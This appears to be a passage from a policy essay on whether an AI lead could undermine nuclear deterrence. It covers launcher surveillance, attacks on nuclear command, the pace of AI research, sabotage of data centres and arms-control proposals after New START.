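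A country could test parts of the system by tracking its own launchers or shooting down its own missiles. Cheap AI engineering would make such tests more common and more varied. This would reduce the attacker's uncertainty, but not about disguises its rival had kept secret. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war, expects AI to make that problem harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may become a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception.

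### Attacks on nuclear command

An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. According to AI Frontiers, AI probably could not take over a warning system, but any software flaws it found might help an attacker delay the system or make officials doubt it.

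Delay would help an attacker only if the rest of the attack was ready. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, which use different software and frequencies. A hacker would need lasting access to several of them, which increases the chance of discovery, and could practise only on copies that might be inaccurate. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves use old technology and are not connected to networks, though AI might still interfere with the systems that carry launch orders.

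Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system was also meant to work after contact with the leadership was lost. A successful cyberattack could therefore cause the launch it was supposed to stop, and one that the victim discovered during a crisis would look like the start of a war.

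### How long the lead would have to last

The two camps disagree mostly about whether an AI lead would last longer than the rival needs to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that a country could become vulnerable for a time if AI improved faster than the country could adapt. Pimpale accepts that defenders will respond, but says the attacker's speed of deployment is decisive.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A lead that short would be gone before most of the satellites were in orbit, so his argument holds only if the lead grows.

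The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep the speed-up from increasing over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

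Whether faster AI progress would widen the gap between countries depends on which countries speed up. Suppose two countries are seven months apart and improving at the same pace. If only the leader's pace doubled, its lead after a year would equal 19 months of progress at the old pace. If both doubled, the follower would reach the leader's present level in three and a half months instead of seven.

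METR's results also come largely from tasks with clear answers, which a computer can often check at once. Military hardware has to go through factories, tests and launches. Pimpale recognises this limit through Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. If a ten-year satellite programme spends six years on design and paperwork and four on building and testing, AI that did all the design and paperwork instantly would still leave four years. Smarter AI would not shorten those four years, though robots that built the satellites faster might.

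Some countermeasures are much quicker than that. A country can put out decoys and netting in months. It can send more launchers and submarines out of their bases in days, which would spoil a surprise attack in peacetime, the version Pimpale considers most feasible. But it might then have to keep them out for years, with a higher risk of accidents. Quieter submarines are among the slowest countermeasures, and took the Soviet Union about ten years.

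On this evidence, the forecast for the mid-2030s looks doubtful for Russia or China if they respond when construction begins. Tens of thousands of new satellites would be hard to miss. The forecast is more plausible for a rival that has few weapons, cannot afford to keep them dispersed, or fails to use the first years of warning.

### Coercion and preventive action

People who say that AI could end deterrence have several outcomes in mind. The leading country might carry out a successful disarming strike. Even if such a strike would fail, the leading country might use a perceived advantage to make demands, or the lagging country might act to stop the advantage from developing.

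Coercion requires leaders in the lagging country to believe that their weapons might not survive. Pimpale suggests that if the leading country built its systems openly, its rival might give in without a war. But building them openly would also let the rival study them and prepare.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a state with superior technology can make its rivals obey. They point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it give way on what matters most to it. This example does not fully answer Pimpale's argument, because North Korea still trusts its weapons to deter an attack. The period when only the United States had nuclear weapons is a closer parallel, and the United States did not use that monopoly to disarm or dominate the Soviet Union.

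An AI lead could also change which country backs down in a dispute, even if it didn't threaten anybody's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win conventional wars in third countries, where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. The losing power could still protect its own territory but would have much less influence abroad.

Preventive action could come earliest, because it depends on what a government expects its rival to be able to do later. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making the threat of sabotage against AI projects a deliberate policy. Sabotage would have to come early, since destroying a data centre would achieve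 little once its owner had trained the AI and built the weapons.

Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be half as bad as a nuclear war. It believes it could prevent domination by attacking the rival's data centres, at a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If it wants only to minimise expected harm, it should attack when it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If covert sabotage would work as well and carried only a 1 percent risk, the threshold would be 2 percent, and a worried government could put the chance of domination above that on very little evidence.

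A government that decided against sabotage might still change how it controls its nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think the United States might give more people authority to launch if it feared that AI-guided drones could kill the president. Other countries might set their missiles to fire automatically, or threaten to wreck the climate by exploding a hidden stockpile, which no missile defence could prevent.

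Outsiders will also struggle to judge the size of an AI lead. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. A foreign government reading the assessment would learn that AI research had sped up sharply, but would not see the best evidence of how far the acceleration might go. Sarah Kreps argues in the same RAND collection that a long period of such uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness would reassure a rival that overestimated the lead, but it could alarm one that had not realised how far behind it was.

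## Proposals to keep retaliatory forces secure

An AI lead cannot open a counterforce gap if the lagging country's weapons stay secure. Rivals could agree to limit surveillance or to leave certain targets alone. Each could also protect its own forces without an agreement. Agreement has become harder since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026.

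### Arms control after New START

New START came into force in 2011 and capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps.

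Moscow offered to keep the main limits after New START ended. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. A source told Kommersant that by August there was no dialogue. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

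In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty covering all nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). Three days later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date and announced no arms-control talks. China still rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the declaration and points out that its vow about nuclear war repeats one that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. But Beijing had suspended its arms-control talks with Washington in 2024, so even an undated promise to talk is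 some progress.

The end of New START could also widen a counterforce gap between the United States and China. CSIS doubted that Washington could safely attack China's nuclear forces, partly because an attack would use too many of the warheads not reserved for Russia. Without the treaty's cap, the United States can ease that shortage by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles.

### When a leading country accepts limits

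In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They cut this to one site in 1974. The United States accepted the limits even though it had the more advanced technology. Many Americans doubted that the system would work, and in 1969 the Senate had split evenly over building it. In return, Washington also got a freeze on Soviet missile launchers, which were multiplying faster than American ones.

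Compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was fairly easy to check because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was weak and Washington wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

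The same negotiators failed to limit MIRVs, which are multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The United States first tested them in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, several years before the Soviet Union. In 1970, Washington proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. Moscow proposed a ban that allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side accepted the other's proposal.

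By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had put enough accurate warheads on its larger missiles to threaten American silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the arms control talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of putting multiple warheads on missiles.

The United States kept multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), an effective weapon, after giving up another that it doubted would work. AI surveillance looks more like MIRVs, because American forces already rely on it in conventional wars. Kissinger came to regret MIRVs, but his regret may not persuade today's officials to limit AI surveillance, because the United States is less exposed to it. Soviet MIRVs threatened American silos, whereas the United States has no mobile land-based launchers for China to find with AI.

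### Why negotiators would have to count satellites

Missile launchers are large, come from known factories and need bases, whereas anyone with access to a recognition program can copy it in minutes, and the same program may also find tanks. Ankit Panda, in the Federation of American Scientists collection, explains that nuclear inspectors can work from the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. There is no equivalent threshold of computing power for a dangerous AI system, because its data and training methods matter too.

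Other countries could not see how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, but they could watch flight tests. The SALT II agreement of 1979 therefore treated every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. New recognition software is harder to monitor than MIRVs were, because a military can test it on old images without other countries seeing.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. Such marking might help with other problems, but Maven is already known to be a military system, and a watermark would not show whether the system could recognise a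 Chinese launcher under netting.

A limit on surveillance would have to apply to hardware, such as the number of radar satellites that can track vehicles. The United States, China and probably Russia would all have to accept it. Each could count the others' satellites with telescopes and radar, but would have to infer what some of them did. Halving the number of evenly spaced satellites would double the time a launcher goes unseen between passes and quadruple the area it could reach by road in open country.

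A cap on radar satellites would mainly help China and Russia, and it would weaken the United States in conventional wars, where the same satellites track tanks and ships. Private companies also sell radar images, so a treaty that ignored them would leave a large loophole. The United States seems very unlikely to agree while it is spending more on these satellites every year.

A treaty could also limit interceptors, as the ABM Treaty did. With 300 interceptors as accurate as today's, the United States would have a 99 percent chance of stopping every one of 30 surviving Chinese warheads. With 100, the ABM Treaty's limit after 1974, the chance would be about 10 percent. Satellites can see ground-based interceptor silos, and a large number of interceptors in orbit would also be hard to hide. But the United States wants protection from North Korea, and a system big enough for that could also stop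 some of the Chinese warheads that survived an American attack.

### Leaving missile submarines alone

Navies could agree not to hunt missile submarines in certain patrol areas, an idea that arms-control specialists discussed during the Cold War. A zone in the South China Sea would need American and Chinese consent, and Washington would want its allies to respect it. If the agreement held, it would protect China's few patrolling boats more than any plausible reduction in their noise would.

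Nobody has a good way to check compliance, because an attack submarine would stay hidden whether or not it obeyed the rule. China could look for intruders with its coastal sensors, but publishing their data would reveal the sensors' locations to the US Navy.

Confining submarines to a known area would also make cheating more rewarding. In Stefanick's example, ten hunters searching three million square kilometres have about a 62 percent chance of finding a single boat within 60 days. If the boat had to stay within one million square kilometres, the chance would be about 95 percent. A larger zone would be safer for China, but the US Navy would object even more because Chinese attack submarines could shelter there during a war over Taiwan.

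### Promises about command systems and warning satellites

A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would protect a country's ability to order retaliation, though it would not make launchers harder to find. A similar pledge for early-warning satellites would make a country less likely to mistake a blinded sensor for the start of a nuclear attack. All nine nuclear powers could make these pledges, but the United States, Russia and China matter most because they have the most advanced anti-satellite and cyber weapons. New START barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites used to verify compliance with the treaty, but that ban has lapsed.

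Other countries would notice an attack on a satellite, but they might never detect malicious code in a command network. Breaking into a network to collect information also looks much like preparing to shut it down, so a serious pledge not to interfere with these networks would have to forbid both spying and sabotage. Intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to give up that access.

The pledge would also be hard to keep in a conventional war. American warning satellites help track conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so China would have a military reason to blind them in a war over Taiwan. The United States can act without other countries' agreement by investing in AI-enabled space and cyber systems that are harder to disrupt, which CNAS recommends partly to reduce the incentive to attack them.

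### Human control and fail-safe reviews

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so a president could use AI to find China's launchers, track them and match a weapon to each one, and still comply by personally ordering the strike. Austin Long, also in the Federation of American Scientists collection, calls such agreements "the lowest-hanging fruit".

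The collection's policy options show how easy it is to overlook the risks of surveillance. They list sorting satellite images among the lower-risk uses of AI that the US government should favour, although the same document warns that AI could expose hidden weapons and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Sorting images poses little danger to the country doing it, but more to the country whose launchers appear in them.

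Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to the principle of human control. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. His suggestion that countries move away from prompt retaliation would do more to prevent launches based on false alarms, but a country that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first hour of an attack will not want to wait before retaliating.

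Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks of how a country's nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They require no agreement with other countries. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can adequately test a system before using it. She adds that human control means little if officials depend on AI assessments they have no time to question.

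A review could make a counterforce gap less dangerous, though it would not narrow the gap. Reviewers could ask, for example, whether an estimate that only five enemy launchers would survive depended on a single recognition program. Governments would probably keep the findings secret, so a rival would learn little from them. A review limited to nuclear systems might also miss software such as Maven, which the rival may fear most.

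### Data exchanges and crisis channels

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about signs of interference with their warning systems, and in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China and Russia also have a launch-notice agreement. A similar agreement between China and the United States would require few resources, and each could check the other's compliance by watching its launches.

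Data about launchers is more sensitive. The START treaty of 1991 confined road-mobile launchers to listed bases in peacetime and let each side ask the other to display them in the open for its satellites. The Soviet Union could accept these terms because it had thousands of other warheads. China has fewer to spare, and an adversary could use a list of its bases to target them.

A warning that launchers were leaving their bases for an exercise could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But it would also show the leading country exactly when its best chance to strike was about to disappear. The safer course for China would be to follow Li's advice to move launchers in peacetime, and announce only that exercises were happening that month.

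Communication channels are least reliable when relations are bad. China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Officials may stop taking calls during a crisis, which is a reason to set up simple, automatic notices beforehand.

### Sabotage or resilience

Another proposal deals with the AI race itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling its training and, if necessary, by damaging its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast that superintelligence, meaning AI far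 more capable than people, could produce a good missile defence and so undermine a rival's second strike.

Deterrence between countries developing AI would not require a treaty, but each country would have to know what the other was building and be able to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for stability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are open to carefully designed deterrence but note that it could become unstable if AI projects were too hard to hack.

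Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that sabotage deterrence reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas sabotage deterrence has both sides preparing to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, or would know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that spies and cyber forces already prepare for such attacks, and that stopping a rival's bid for dominance is self-defence. However, a war could still start even if both countries were sincere in claiming self-defence.

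Sabotaging the most advanced AI projects is also a poor way to prevent a counterforce gap. Finding launchers may need only a good enough model trained on the right images, which such an attack would not affect. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the lagging country could probably steal leading models and protect its nuclear systems well enough to keep a credible second strike. If so, it would have less reason to risk sabotage.

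*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to any AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce. The strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. It does not require China's consent or depend on Washington guessing when a rival is about to reach AGI.

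Mueller had already pointed out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a defender relying on protection must commit resources in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever was left exposed. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique, also finds it inconsistent to doubt that spies could recognise the approach of AGI but expect them to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. That objection is weaker where the military use needs hardware, because hundreds of new tracking satellites are much easier to see than a training run.

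A bigger difficulty is that Rideout protects the United States, and American resilience could widen the gap if China's forces did not become more secure too. China could follow the same strategy, but *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a country without a comparable AI base could not improve its defences fast enough. The concern is greatest for countermeasures that take a long time to develop, such as quieter submarines. Mazarr would add formal promises between the two countries not to attack each other's AI projects. Such promises are easy to make, but their value depends on how far the two countries trust each other.

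### Should the leader want its rival's forces to be secure?

Lieber and Press advise the United States to strengthen counterforce and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They argue that deterrence may fail, and that destroying enemy weapons would then save American lives. The ability to do so might also make allies more confident that Washington would risk its own cities to defend them. Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from a Chinese attack, because the effort would provide little protection and make a crisis more dangerous.

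The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose counterforce would cut the number of warheads hitting the United States from 100 to five. If those five did 40 percent of the harm of all 100, counterforce would reduce expected harm only if it made nuclear war less than 2.5 times as likely. If every warhead did equal harm, the limit would be 20 times as likely.

These figures assume that the American attack always arrives before the rival fires. If the rival launched everything on warning half the time, the break-even points would fall to about 1.4 and 1.9. A country that fears losing its missiles to counterforce is more likely to adopt launch on warning, which can eliminate much of the benefit of counterforce.

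Lieber and Press's advice is least convincing against Russia, because it has thousands of warheads and can already launch on warning. The advice is more tempting against North Korea, whose arsenal is so small that a successful strike could save several cities. But North Korea also has the fewest ways to protect its weapons, and it has responded by passing a law that threatens automatic retaliation.
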